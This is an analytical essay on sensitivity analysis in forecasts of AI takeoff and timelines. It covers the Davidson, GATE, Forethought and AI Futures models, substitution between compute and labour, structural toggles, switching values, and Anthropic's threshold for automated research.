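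The seven inputs do not include the growth of human investment, perhaps because AI soon contributes more. Takeoff begins when AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks. *Takeoff speeds report*, the first full part of Davidson's study, estimates that once AI can do about 25%, automation adds more to software and chip research than rising investment does. For spending on chips, the threshold is about 45%. Bottlenecks would raise both thresholds somewhat.

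Bottlenecks rank only sixth among the inputs, although they can change the benefit of partial automation several-fold. If AI does a share x of the tasks, it multiplies output by at least 1/(1 − x), the factor in Kwa's uplift formula. With unlimited AI labour and Davidson's best guess for the bottleneck, the multiplier rises to 1/(1 − x)³. Automating half the tasks therefore multiplies output by 2 to 8.

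Davidson's personal forecast, with 10th and 90th percentiles of 0.3 and 20 years, had a wider range than his simulation. He was allowing for sudden jumps in AI capability and for delays in developing and deploying AI, neither of which the model has inputs for.

### Why a smaller gap can mean later AI

A simple example shows how much a smaller gap can delay fully capable AI. Suppose that such AI needs 12 orders of magnitude more effective compute than today's largest training run. Human effort alone adds half an order a year, and during takeoff AI makes progress 2.5 times as fast, which is about the average effect Davidson found. The illustrative results in years are:

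| Gap in orders of magnitude | Time before takeoff | Length of takeoff | Time until fully capable AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 1.6 | 21.6 |
| 4 | 16 | 3.2 | 19.2 |
| 6 | 12 | 4.8 | 16.8 |

Each extra order of magnitude in the gap lengthens takeoff by 0.8 years but makes fully capable AI arrive 1.2 years earlier, because AI helps with more of the work needed to get there. A value that Davidson labelled "aggressive" for takeoff speed can therefore be conservative for the arrival date.

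### The same gap in GATE

Epoch AI's GATE model also uses Davidson's gap. The share of tasks that AI can do stays at its initial level until effective compute reaches the bottom of the gap. The share then rises by the same amount with every tenfold increase in effective compute, and reaches 100% at the top. If the initial share is close to zero, each tenfold increase automates about 25% of tasks when the gap is four orders of magnitude, and about 12.5% when it is eight.

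*GATE* describes the speed of automation as "primarily governed" by the gap, with the compute needed for full automation as another important input. This describes the automation equation, so it is weaker evidence than a test that varies every input across its range. How long automation takes also depends on how quickly effective compute grows, and therefore on investment, the returns to research, and the cost of expanding chip production quickly.

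The returns to research appear to affect takeoff speed less than one might expect. Even with modest returns, *GATE* projects enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades. This is probably partly because the model's investors foresee the profits from automation and may put more than 10% of world output into computing power. The model also assumes that enough compute can automate any task, and varying the research inputs does not test that assumption.

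Economic growth can also depend heavily on inputs that do not change how quickly AI becomes capable. One is how well work on one task substitutes for work on another. If it substitutes poorly, the tasks that AI cannot yet do hold back total output. Another is whether displaced workers can move into those tasks, which hold back output more if they cannot.

### Speed-up, returns and limits

Davidson and Houlden built a smaller model for the research organisation Forethought in 2025. It starts when AI can do all AI research, with each human researcher replaced by 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. Computing power then stays constant, so all further progress comes from software. The model has three main inputs:

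| Input | Low | Median | High | What it controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 | How fast progress is at the start |
| Returns to software research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 | Whether progress then accelerates |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of progress at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 | How far progress can go |

The returns r are the number of times software doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. Each doubling of software takes

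2^(p(1/r − 1))

times as long as the one before. Here p measures how much extra parallel labour speeds up research, and Forethought considers it less important than the three main inputs. If r is above 1, each doubling is shorter than the last and progress accelerates. If r is below 1, progress slows down from the start.

Acceleration cannot continue indefinitely, because r falls steadily as software improves and reaches zero at the limit. If D is the distance to the limit and r is the starting value, r drops to 1 and acceleration stops after D(1 − 1/r) years' worth of progress. With both inputs at their medians, progress accelerates for only the first 1.8 of the 11 years' worth available. Raising r to 3.6 extends this to 7.9 years' worth, while raising D to 16 extends it only to 2.7. D does not affect whether progress accelerates, but it sets the level at which software stops improving.

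The median value of r is uncertain because it comes from a chain of adjustments. In computer vision, efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of the number of researchers. Forethought raises this figure to 4 to count gains in capability and improvements made after the main training run. It then lowers the figure to 3 because computing power for experiments stops growing, to 1.7 because researchers can no longer exploit ever-larger hardware, and to 1.2 because returns get worse over time. If any one of these factors were 20% too high, the median would fall to 1, and half the simulated runs would slow down from the start.

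The initial speed-up is less uncertain in direction, but estimates of it still span a 16-fold range. Surveys of researchers implied figures of 10, 21 and 28, and a simple economic model gave 15. Forethought chose a lower median of 8, partly because earlier AI systems will already have made the easiest improvements.

In the simulation, there was a 57% chance that at least three years of AI progress would happen within one year, and an 18% chance of at least ten years. The initial speed-up alone nearly reproduces both figures. Forethought assumes that software has contributed half of recent progress, so software has to advance six years to match three years of overall progress. If the pace never changed after the initial speed-up, six years of software progress in one year would require a speed-up of at least 6, and 60% of the draws had one that large. Ten years of overall progress would require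 a speed-up of at least 20, and 17% of the draws had that.

The returns and the limits still matter in individual runs, but the runs they speed up offset the runs they slow down. The distance to the limits also matters for the larger result, ten years of progress, which is impossible in the 40% of draws where the distance is less than ten years. Learning that the distance was more than ten years would raise the chance of that result from 18% to about 30%. This would matter less for the three-year result, because the distance is never less than six years.

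Forethought found a similar pattern in a variant that starts with today's AI and phases in the speed-up, and so uses a higher median for r (1.7) and a longer median distance (14 years). These changes nearly doubled the chance of ten years of progress in one year, from 17% to 32%, but raised the chance of three years of progress in one year only from 56% to 59%.

### Research taste in the AI Futures Model

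In the AI Futures Model, the time from the Automated Coder to superintelligence depends most on how quickly AI's research taste improves as effective compute grows. Thomas Kwa's notes on the model's sensitivity analysis list six other inputs that could each stretch this period beyond six and a half years:

- how far AI must progress beyond the Superhuman AI Researcher to outperform top experts at nearly all cognitive work
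- the growth rate of software efficiency in 2024
- how much better the best human researchers' taste is than the median researcher's
- how much research slows down with a tenth of the computing power for experiments
- how fast research could go with unlimited coding labour
- the research taste of the Automated Coder when it first arrives

The model measures taste by its effect on the value of experiments. A median human researcher has a taste of 1, and a researcher at the 99.9th percentile, about 3.1 standard deviations higher, has a taste of 3.7. Each standard deviation therefore multiplies taste by about 1.5. AI's taste rises by a fixed number of standard deviations with each doubling of effective compute. AI first replaces the researchers with the worst taste, so a company's average taste improves slowly until AI surpasses most of its staff.

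Research effort is taste multiplied by the rate of useful experiments. If that rate stays constant and AI sets the research direction, taste grows in proportion to S^m, where S is software efficiency and m is the number of times taste doubles for each doubling of effective compute. The growth rate of software is then

S′/S = k × S^(m − β),

where k is a constant and β is the rate at which improvements get harder. Better taste can sustain acceleration on its own if m is greater than β. If m exceeds β by 0.1, ten doublings of software double the pace of progress. If m is 0.1 below β, ten doublings halve it.

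This condition helps to explain the ranking. The number of standard deviations gained per doubling of effective compute, multiplied by log₂(3.7)/3.1 (about 0.61), gives m, so m depends on the product of the rate at which AI's taste improves and the spread of human taste. The 2024 growth rate of software may matter because it is evidence about β. If research effort was growing at a known, steady rate, faster software growth would imply that improvements were getting harder more slowly.

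With Eli Lifland's inputs in December 2025, 38% of runs met the condition. Takeoff could be fast even in runs that didn't meet it, because computing power and coding labour also contribute to progress. The median run took five years to get from the Automated Coder to superintelligence. After adjusting for what the model leaves out, Lifland gave a median of two years. Daniel Kokotajlo's median was one and a half years.

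The weakest part of this calculation is the extrapolation beyond human ability. If the pattern continued, an AI nine standard deviations above the median researcher would choose experiments about 50 times as valuable as that researcher's, and Kwa doubted that anyone could know this. Lifland pointed to a survey of 12 people whose answers suggested that taste rises by a similar factor per standard deviation across the upper half of the human range. He advised taking the survey with "a huge grain of salt", and it provides no evidence about AI far above the human range. The model does cap taste, which eventually slows its growth. Kwa called for direct experiments on research taste.

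### Can labour replace experiments?

Automating research greatly increases the supply of labour but does not immediately provide more chips. AI researchers might make up for the limited supply of chips by designing experiments more carefully, choosing better ones, or testing ideas in small models. Sceptics reply that researchers eventually have to test ideas at full scale. For example, multi-query attention, a technique that reduces the memory traffic of a running language model, brings little benefit in small models and much more in large ones. Other techniques, such as layer normalisation, which makes training more stable, help at every size.

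Economists describe this trade-off with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing power, a company that minimises its costs uses σ% more computing power per worker. A common equation for research effort is

F = (γC^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ,

where C is computing power for experiments, L is labour and γ is the weight on computing power. When σ is above 1, the two are substitutes, and more labour can make up for a shortage of computing power. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and a fixed amount of computing power limits what any amount of labour can achieve.

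This illustrative table shows what happens to research effort if labour increases 900-fold, as in Forethought's scenario, while computing power stays fixed and both have equal weight:

| Elasticity, σ | Increase in research effort | Limit with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1-fold | 1.1-fold |
| 0.5 | 2-fold | 2-fold |
| 0.87 | 13-fold | 88-fold |
| 1 | 30-fold | None |
| 2.58 | 300-fold | None |

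*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The data set has 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. The paper compares computing power per employee with the ratio of wages to computing prices, and gets opposite answers from two versions of the model.

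The first version counts all computing power used for research. As computing became much cheaper relative to labour, wages made up a shrinking share of research costs, which implies that computing and labour are substitutes. The estimated elasticity of substitution was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34.

The second version counts the experiments a company could run at close to the scale of its largest models. As those models grew, each experiment became more expensive relative to wages. In this version, a shrinking wage share therefore implies that labour and experiments are complements. The estimated elasticity of substitution was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At an elasticity of zero, extra labour would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

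Neither result settles the dispute. Whitfill and Wu had better data for the first version, but if it were correct, adding the size of training runs to the equation should not have changed the estimate. The second version depends heavily on the assumption that every company spent a third as much on research computing as on training in every year, a ratio taken from one report of OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and Whitfill and Wu warn that the estimate could be badly wrong because of it. It also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, which probably explains much of the close fit.

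The choice between the two versions decides whether software progress can keep accelerating with fixed computing power. In the notation used for Kwa's model, Whitfill and Wu's conditions are:

| Elasticity | Condition for explosive growth |
|---|---|
| σ below 1 | β < 0 |
| σ equal to 1 | (1 − γ)λ > β |
| σ above 1 | λ > β |

Here λ measures how well research effort can run in parallel. Forethought's median inputs correspond to λ = 0.6, γ = 0.5 and β = 0.25. They narrowly meet the middle condition, since 0.30 is greater than 0.25, and easily meet the last. They fail the first, which would require software improvements to get easier over time, something Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

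These conditions apply to endless growth, so they are a poor guide to the next few years. The AI Futures Model uses a median ρ of −0.155, which corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.87. Under Whitfill and Wu's rule, an explosion is then impossible unless β is negative. But in the illustrative table, research effort could still rise almost 90-fold before computing power stopped it. With an elasticity of 0.1, research effort could hardly rise, although the rule gives the same result in both cases.

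### Why models rank substitution differently

Several models can't be used to rank the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power against other inputs, because they fix its value or leave it out. Forethought sets it to 1 and calls this an important assumption. Kwa's model for METR also implies an elasticity of 1, because it multiplies powers of labour and computing power. Tadepalli leaves bottlenecks from experiment compute out of his model, so the substitution input in his Sobol analysis describes only how research tasks replace one another, and its low index is not evidence that experiment compute is unimportant.

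The elasticity also matters less when labour and computing power grow together. If both increase tenfold, F increases tenfold whatever σ is. The elasticity matters most in scenarios such as Forethought's, where labour grows greatly and computing power stays fixed. Other shortages can slow the feedback from better AI to faster research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) includes shortages of human labour for tasks AI cannot do and of computing power for training new models.

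In the AI Futures Model, research taste can get around the bottleneck. The elasticity limits how many useful experiments a company can run, but it doesn't limit taste, which multiplies the value of each experiment and can improve until it reaches its own ceiling. Progress could accelerate even if labour and experiments were perfect complements, as long as m was greater than β. Whitfill and Wu treat all labour as equal in quality, so neither of their estimates measures how much more a better researcher could gain from the same experiments.

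## What do on/off switches show that sliders do not?

A toggle is a switch that adds, removes or replaces a mechanism in a model. An ordinary sensitivity test works like a slider, changing an input while the equations stay the same. If a mechanism is missing from the equations, it has no effect in any run, so it adds nothing to a tornado chart or a Sobol index, however widely the modeller varies the other inputs.

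Until August 2026, the AI Futures Model left out the time a company needs to train a new AI after improving its algorithms, and none of the model's inputs represented that delay. In a very fast takeoff, researchers might find improvements sooner than the company could train AIs that use them. In AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), adding a simulated training run made takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely.

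A slider can sometimes reproduce the effect of a missing mechanism, but usually only near one set of inputs. Suppose the invented model needs a final training run of six months, which raises T in the base case from 28 months to 34. Raising the first doubling time d by 21%, from 4 months to 4.9, gives the same date. But in a faster scenario with d = 3 and n = 4, the training run raises T from 12 months to 18, while a 21% increase in d raises it only to 14.6. These figures are illustrative.

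Some sliders have a setting that works as an off switch. For example, setting the growth factor g to 1 removes acceleration from the invented model. This works only because the equation already contains g.

### Davidson's takeoff, step by step

Davidson built up his estimate of takeoff speed in stages, and the results show roughly what each stage contributed:

| Version | Takeoff in years |
|---|---|
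| Simple division, with human investment only | 8 |
| Full Takeoff Model, with human investment only | 12 |
| The same model with partial automation | 5 |
| Monte Carlo median, without impossible combinations of inputs | 4 |
| Monte Carlo median, if AI research may also be easier to automate | 3 |

The second version is slower than the first because it models investment more carefully and includes extra bottlenecks. The third lets partly capable AI speed up research on software and chips. It also lets AI raise economic output, which pays for larger training runs. The last two steps change which input values the simulation draws, so they are closer to sliders than to toggles.

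Partial automation makes the largest difference, and a slider for human investment could not easily reproduce it. Crossing four orders of magnitude in five years instead of 12 raises the required average pace from a third of an order a year to 0.8. In the simple version, Davidson expected human investment to provide about 0.7 a year at first and 0.4 later, so even the initial pace would be too slow for a five-year crossing.

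Faster investment would also produce the wrong pattern of growth. In Davidson's simulation, the median doubling time of software efficiency fell from 2.9 years a decade before full automation to 1.2 years with two years to go and 0.2 years with one year to go. That acceleration comes largely from the feedback. To find out whether software, chips or economic output matters most, though, a modeller would need a separate switch for each kind of feedback rather than a single switch for all three.

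The same feedback moved the date of fully capable AI about six years earlier than in Cotra's model. Faster growth in spending on the largest training run moved it another two years earlier, but other differences made it later. With Davidson's best guesses, the date moved from 2050 to 2044, a net change of six years.

Davidson's model had no on/off switches for sudden jumps in capability or practical delays, so he adjusted its results for them using his own judgment. He added about ten percentage points to the chance of a takeoff shorter than a year and generally lengthened takeoff by about 30%.

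Even the direction of such an adjustment can be uncertain. If companies are slow to use new AI, it contributes less to research and takeoff lasts longer. But if they adopt weak AI more slowly than strong AI, this may delay the start of takeoff more than the end, making takeoff shorter. Modelling the delays explicitly would show which effect is larger under a given set of assumptions.

### Adding time to a risk model

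In 2021 Joe Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated the risk of a catastrophe caused by AI that humans cannot control. His model multiplies the probabilities of six steps, all of which must happen for the catastrophe to occur. It does not represent the time between the steps.

A modeller with experience in health economics later reworked it for an Open Philanthropy essay contest. The new version simulates which of three outcomes happens first: the AI catastrophe, an unrelated catastrophe, or a complete solution to the problem of controlling AI. Whichever comes first prevents the others. The modeller took probabilities and dates from a 2022 survey of people concerned with AI risk, then ran the model thousands of times. Each run kept the probability of each step at its survey average, so differences in the probabilities could not explain the result.

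Adding time lowered the estimated risk from 9.8% to 6.7%. About a fifth of respondents expected the solution to come before the catastrophe, and the simulation included their answers. In a model that used only the median dates, the solution would always come too late, because the median date for a solution was 2060, a few years after the median date for a catastrophe. Some of the lost probability went to other disasters, such as nuclear war, so the total risk to humanity fell by less.

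The modeller concluded that researchers had put too much effort into refining inputs and too little into questioning the structure of their models. A search of three online forums had found many ways of estimating inputs but only one published structure, Carlsmith's. More precise inputs cannot correct a structural error, so the modeller expected further work on structure to be more valuable.

This is good evidence that structure can matter, but weak evidence that it usually matters more than inputs. The modeller chose an assumption that other researchers had already questioned, and did not compare its effect with that of a typical input error. By contrast, *Functional ANOVA with Multiple Distributions* (2018) cites a finding that in climate economics, uncertainty about inputs outweighs uncertainty about model structure.

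In the reworked model, a toggle can also interact with a slider. Moving the invention of AI from 2024 to 2070 roughly halved the risk, because people had more time to find a solution. This effect was larger than that of adding time to the model. In Carlsmith's version, the date of invention could not affect the risk, because nothing in the equation depended on it.

### Explaining a five-year delay

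The AI Futures Model of December 2025 predicted a much later superhuman coder than the horizon model behind *AI 2027*. With every input at Lifland's median, the date moved from January 2027 to December 2031. AI Futures Project divides the difference of about five years as follows:

| Change | Delay in years | Type of change |
|---|---|---|
| New input estimates, mostly for the time-horizon trend | 1 | Input |
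| Less speed-up from AI before the milestone | 2 | Mechanism |
| Slower growth of computing power and staff | 1 | Input |
| Experiments that need computing power | 1 | Mechanism |

About three of the five years therefore came from changes to the mechanisms. The old model treated labour as the only input to software progress, so a shortage of computing power for experiments could not slow research.

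The two-year item has two parts, one of which is an assumption that AI Futures Project had not noticed it was making. In the old model, if AI permanently doubled the pace of research, software efficiency would grow twice as fast forever. This is equivalent to setting β, the rate at which improvements get harder in Kwa's model, to zero. If β is 0.5 and research effort is growing steadily, permanently doubling that effort doubles the growth rate only at first. The rate then falls back towards its old level, and software ends up four times as efficient as it would otherwise have been. A forecaster could not have found this problem with the old model's sliders, because none of them controlled β.

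The other part comes from the old model's higher values for AI's uplift between the present and the milestone. Half of that difference is due to the programming error found earlier, and the rest is due to a more pessimistic method of filling in the intermediate values. The two-year item therefore includes both a corrected mistake and a change of judgement.

In April 2025, Lifland's own median for the superhuman coder was 2030, later than either version of the old model predicted, partly because he suspected unknown mistakes. He later thought 2030 looked more accurate than the model's date.

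The five-year breakdown applies only to one pair of runs. AI Futures Project notes in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) that a run with median inputs can give a very different date from the median of a Monte Carlo simulation. The breakdown also starts from the old model's accelerating curve. Starting from its constant doubling time would leave only 3.25 years to explain.

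### Why the order of changes matters

When two changes interact, the share of a delay that each one explains depends on which comes first. Suppose a forecaster using the invented model, with g = 1, raises d from 4 months to 6 and n from 7 doublings to 10. T rises from 28 months to 60, an increase of 32. The illustrative shares in months are:

| Order | Share of d | Share of n | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
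| d first, then n | 14 | 18 | 32 |
| n first, then d | 20 | 12 | 32 |
| Average | 17 | 15 | 32 |

d appears to matter less than n in the first order but much more in the second. Raising d adds two months to each doubling, so it adds 14 months when there are seven doublings and 20 when there are ten.

Banks face the same problem when they explain why two forecasts of their losses differ. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) notes that the shares assigned to the input changes add up to the full difference whatever order the changes are made in, so a correct total does not show that the shares are right. *Attributing Forecast Gaps to Component Models in Complex Model Suites* (2026) recommends trying every order and averaging the results, which is the same rule that produces Shapley effects. *Explaining the root causes of unit-level changes* (2022) applies this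 rule to changes in mechanisms as well as inputs.

The average is a convention for dividing the interaction. *Axiomatic characterization of pointwise Shapley decompositions* (2023) explains that theory gives no reason to prefer any one order. A narrower question may still have a single correct answer. For example, if the increase in d turned out to be wrong, the new date would move by 20 months, because n is now 10.

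Ratios avoid the problem here, as they do in a tornado chart, because raising d multiplies T by 1.5 in either order. For the same reason, it is probably safer to say that the automation step in Davidson's model makes takeoff about 2.4 times as fast than to say that it saves seven years. It would save fewer years if the gap were smaller.

AI Futures Project's list gives no order for its four changes, and at least two of them plausibly interact. Slower growth in computing power delays larger training runs in either model, but it also slows research once the model assumes that experiments need computing power. Part of the delay could therefore be attributed to either change, depending on which is made first. Averaging over all 24 possible orders would take 16 versions of the model, one for each combination of changes. Someone would have to build the 14 versions between the old model and the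 new one, and some combinations might not make sense.

Changing everything at once avoids having to choose an order, but it can hide effects that cancel out. Kwa's eight-input model for METR simplifies the AI Futures Model by dropping research taste, accelerating horizons and full automation together. It also makes computing power a better substitute for labour, which Kwa says brings the date forward, unlike his other changes. He concluded that the larger model's conclusions were "fairly robust to simplifications". That may be right, but restoring the mechanisms one at a time would show whether each has a small effect or whether large effects offset each other.

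### Giving each version a weight

A forecaster who is unsure which version of a model is right can give each one a probability, and the simulation uses those probabilities to pick a version at random for each run. *Global sensitivity analysis of computer models with functional inputs* (2008) describes a simple way to do this with a "trigger" input, a random number between 0 and 1. A mechanism is off when the number is below 0.5 and on when it is above. The trigger has its own Sobol indices, so the forecaster can rank the mechanism alongside ordinary inputs. In the study that introduced the method, the triggers had small indices, and the researchers concluded that they did not need to model those mechanisms in more detail.

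*Detail or uncertainty?* (2022) similarly treats each modelling choice in energy system models as an extra input with equally likely versions. But the ranking of inputs then depends on the weights given to those versions. In an illustrative case, one version predicts a mean of 28 months and another a mean of 48, each with a standard deviation of 6. With equal weights, the choice of version accounts for 74% of the variance. If the second version has a weight of only 10%, the share falls to 50%, although the mechanism is the same.

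The combined forecast can also give a date that is unlikely under both versions. With equal weights, its mean and median are both 38 months. If each version's results follow a bell curve, the first version gives only a 5% chance of a date later than 38 months, and the second gives only a 5% chance of an earlier one. Raising the first version's weight from 40% to 60% moves the median from 42 months to 34, without new evidence about any input. A forecaster should therefore publish each version's result alongside the combined one.

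Since August 2026 the AI Futures Model has combined its time-horizon, uplift and revenue versions in this way, and each forecaster chooses the weights. According to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, uplift gets the most weight, partly because it is clearer what level of uplift an Automated Coder requires. The model's website also shows each version separately.

Kokotajlo found that the three versions gave nearly the same date, which made him slightly more confident. The agreement counts as some evidence because he chose the inputs before seeing the results, but the versions are not fully independent. He chose the inputs for all three, and according to the update, the forecasters may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their existing views. All three also rely on the same projections of computing power and staff, which the project had not updated since December 2025. An error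 in those projections could move all three dates in the same direction.

Weights can also stand in for an unmodelled mechanism. The AI Futures Model does not include AI speeding up the design and production of chips, which could shorten a slow takeoff. Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, therefore gave each run a maximum takeoff length, chosen with equal probability from two years, five years, ten years and no limit. He also set a minimum of six months in a quarter of the runs, in case research involves slow steps that the model leaves out. He thinks these rules make the forecast more realistic, but they cannot show how quickly chip production would grow or which steps would cause the delay.

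## How far must an input move before the conclusion changes?

An input's switching value, or break-even value, is the value at which the preferred decision or stated conclusion changes. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance examples of appraisal calculations*, which shows British officials how to compare policy options, has separate chapters on sensitivity analysis and switching values.

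The method has three steps:

1. State the decision or conclusion precisely. "AI will arrive soon" has no switching value, but "AI will arrive before 2036" does.
2. Keep every other input at its base value and solve for the value at which the conclusion changes.
3. Estimate how probable it is that the input lies beyond that value.

### Choosing between two safety programmes

Suppose a laboratory has to choose a safety programme before it knows when powerful AI will arrive. An intensive programme spends everything in the next few years, and a steady one spreads the work out. The illustrative payoffs, with a 40% chance of early arrival, are:

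| Programme | Payoff if AI arrives early | Payoff if AI arrives late | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive | 60 | 10 | 30 |
| Steady | 20 | 50 | 38 |

The steady programme is better by 8. If p is the chance of early arrival, the two programmes are equally good when

60p + 10(1 − p) = 20p + 50(1 − p),

which gives p = 0.5. The laboratory should therefore choose the intensive programme only if it thinks early arrival is more likely than not.

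The switching value is 50% because choosing the intensive programme loses 40 if AI arrives late, and choosing the steady one loses the same amount if AI arrives early. If the intensive programme yielded 120 for early arrival instead of 60, wrongly choosing the steady one would lose 100, and the switching value would fall to 40/(40 + 100), or 29%. A forecaster who still put the chance of early arrival at 40% would then recommend the intensive programme.

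Each payoff also has a switching value:

| Input | Base value | Switching value | Change needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of early arrival | 40% | 50% | +25% |
| Steady programme's payoff if late | 50 | 36.7 | −27% |
| Intensive programme's payoff if early | 60 | 80 | +33% |
| Steady programme's payoff if early | 20 | 0 | −100% |
| Intensive programme's payoff if late | 10 | 23.3 | +133% |

These margins have the same weakness as a tornado chart, because they change only one input at a time. Raising the chance of early arrival to 45% and the intensive programme's early payoff to 70 together makes the intensive programme better, by 37 to 36.5, although neither input reaches its own switching value.

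If a forecasting model supplies the chance of early arrival, its inputs have switching values too. Suppose the milestone in the invented model needs ten doublings, every doubling takes the same time, and that time is equally likely to be anything from 3 to 6 months. If "early" means within 42 months, AI arrives early when each doubling takes no more than 4.2 months, which has a probability of 40%. The probability rises to 50% if the milestone needs only 9.3 doublings.

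If today's time horizon were 1.6 times the measured value, which is within METR's error of about a factor of two, two-thirds of a doubling fewer would remain. That error would move the average arrival date by only three months, from 45 months to 42, so today's horizon would rank low on a tornado chart even though the error would be enough to change the decision.

The best choice now depends on the current estimate of an input, even if later evidence might move that estimate past the switching value. If later evidence is equally likely to put the chance of early arrival at 20% or 60%, the current estimate is 40% and the steady programme is still the better choice, but the laboratory has an even chance of later wanting to switch.

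### Kwa's claim about 2036

In his note for METR, Thomas Kwa argues that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress hits a wall or someone deliberately slows it. He bases this on two results from his own model. Rapidly worsening returns alone (β = 0.9) still give a median of 2034, and slow automation alone delays the median to 2036 only if 1/v exceeds 3.6. Kwa infers that a later date would need both.

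The two figures don't support that inference. Kwa varied 1/v while drawing β from its whole range, so a 1/v above 3.6 delays the median past the start of 2036 without an unusually high β. His range for 1/v extends to 4.2, so it includes such values.

Varying the two inputs together gives a more accurate statement. This illustrative table comes from solving Kwa's equations approximately, with the remaining inputs at the middle of their ranges:

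| β | Value of 1/v above which 99% automation comes after the start of 2036 |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | 4.2 |
| 0.65 | 3.6 |
| 0.9 | 3.1 |
| 1 | 3.0 |

With β at its midpoint of 0.65, the calculation reproduces Kwa's figure of 3.6. He is right that neither input can delay the date past the start of 2036 when the other is very favourable. If β is below about 0.5, even the slowest automation in his range isn't enough, and if 1/v is below about 3.0, even the highest β isn't enough. But automation has to be slower than its midpoint of 2.85, whereas β only has to be above the lower part of its range.

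Kwa's break-even figures don't show how likely the inputs are to cross them, which has to be calculated from the inputs' distributions. If his triangular distribution for 1/v peaks at its midpoint, about 10% of draws are above 3.6. With the narrower range that David Rein prefers, 2.1 to 4.2, the share is 16%, so Rein has more reason than Kwa to worry about the same switching value. If β varies as well, about 11% of the draws from Kwa's ranges fall beyond the boundary in the table.

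Kwa's exception for hitting a wall is harder to test. He describes a wall as slower growth in computing power and staff, together with no breakthroughs in AI design and nothing new that laboratories could usefully spend money on. His model already slows the growth of computing power and staff from 2029, so the base case includes part of the exception.

With β and 1/v at their midpoints, the same approximate calculation puts the switching value for this exception at about 1.4-fold annual growth in computing power from 2029 onwards. If growth is slower than that, 99% automation comes after the start of 2036. Kwa assumed that computing power would roughly double each year in the early 2030s, so "hitting a wall" could mean only a marked slowdown in growth.

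All these figures apply to one model and to 99% automation, which is not quite the same milestone as superhuman AI researchers. They cannot show that every reasonable model agrees. Kwa himself reports that changing the growth factor can move the AI Futures Model's date for the Automated Coder to 2049, so to support his broader claim he needs a reason to reject the growth factor that produces that date.

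### A threshold at twice the old pace

Anthropic has written a switching value into its safety rules. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) links stronger safety plans to the automation of AI research and gives two ways of meeting the threshold. One is for AI to be able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other has two conditions:

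- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the earlier rate. The new rate must be double what the company would expect without significant help from AI, and also double the fastest rate it had seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
- Automation of research or engineering plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that continuing the trend would probably bring still faster progress.

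Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithms each improve 3-fold a year, for a combined 9-fold gain. Doubling that rate gives an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in a year. Anthropic clarified this definition in version 3.1 of the policy because readers could have taken the threshold to mean a doubling of researchers' productivity.

The two readings give very different switching values. If computing power keeps growing 3-fold a year, algorithms have to improve 27-fold for the combined growth to reach 81-fold, or three times their old pace on a logarithmic scale. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, assumes they have to improve two to three times as fast as before. If labour and computing power for experiments are about equally important, the uplift to labour has to be roughly the square of that,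 or four- to nine-fold. Cotra raises her estimate to about tenfold because faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner. These figures are rough, but a company whose researchers had only doubled their productivity would probably be well short of the threshold.

Anthropic's own estimates of the acceleration were close to a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company's public risk report of August 2026 put it at "less than a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, though it considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators.

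METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not.

In November METR, which had studied Anthropic's internal data, judged that capabilities on well-specified tasks were improving about twice as fast as before. It would not have been surprised by a speedup of 1.3 times or 3 times, which are on opposite sides of the threshold.

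METR measured recent progress against the period from March 2024 to October 2025, but the policy also requires a comparison with the fastest extended progress without significant AI help. If that rate were 10% higher than METR's baseline, a twofold acceleration by METR's measure would be about 1.8-fold by the policy's.

The second condition has no such numerical boundary, because Anthropic's rule only requires AI's contribution to be plausible and substantial. Brinsa reports METR's subjective estimate that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase by October, which would probably satisfy the rule. A stricter rule could require AI's contribution alone to double the pace. If progress is twice as fast, an 80% share gives AI only 0.8 of the additional 1.0, so the total pace would have to reach 2.25 times the original to meet the stricter rule.

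### Measuring close to the threshold

A small change in an estimate affects the answer most when the estimate is near the switching value. In this illustrative table, the error in each estimate follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3, and new evidence then raises the estimate by 0.1:

| Estimated acceleration | Chance that the true value is at least 2 | Chance after the estimate rises by 0.1 |
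|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 2% | 5% |
| 1.97 | 46% | 59% |
| 2.6 | 98% | 99% |

The same evidence moves the probability by 13 percentage points near the threshold, but by only one to three points further away. Near the threshold it also changes which answer is more likely.

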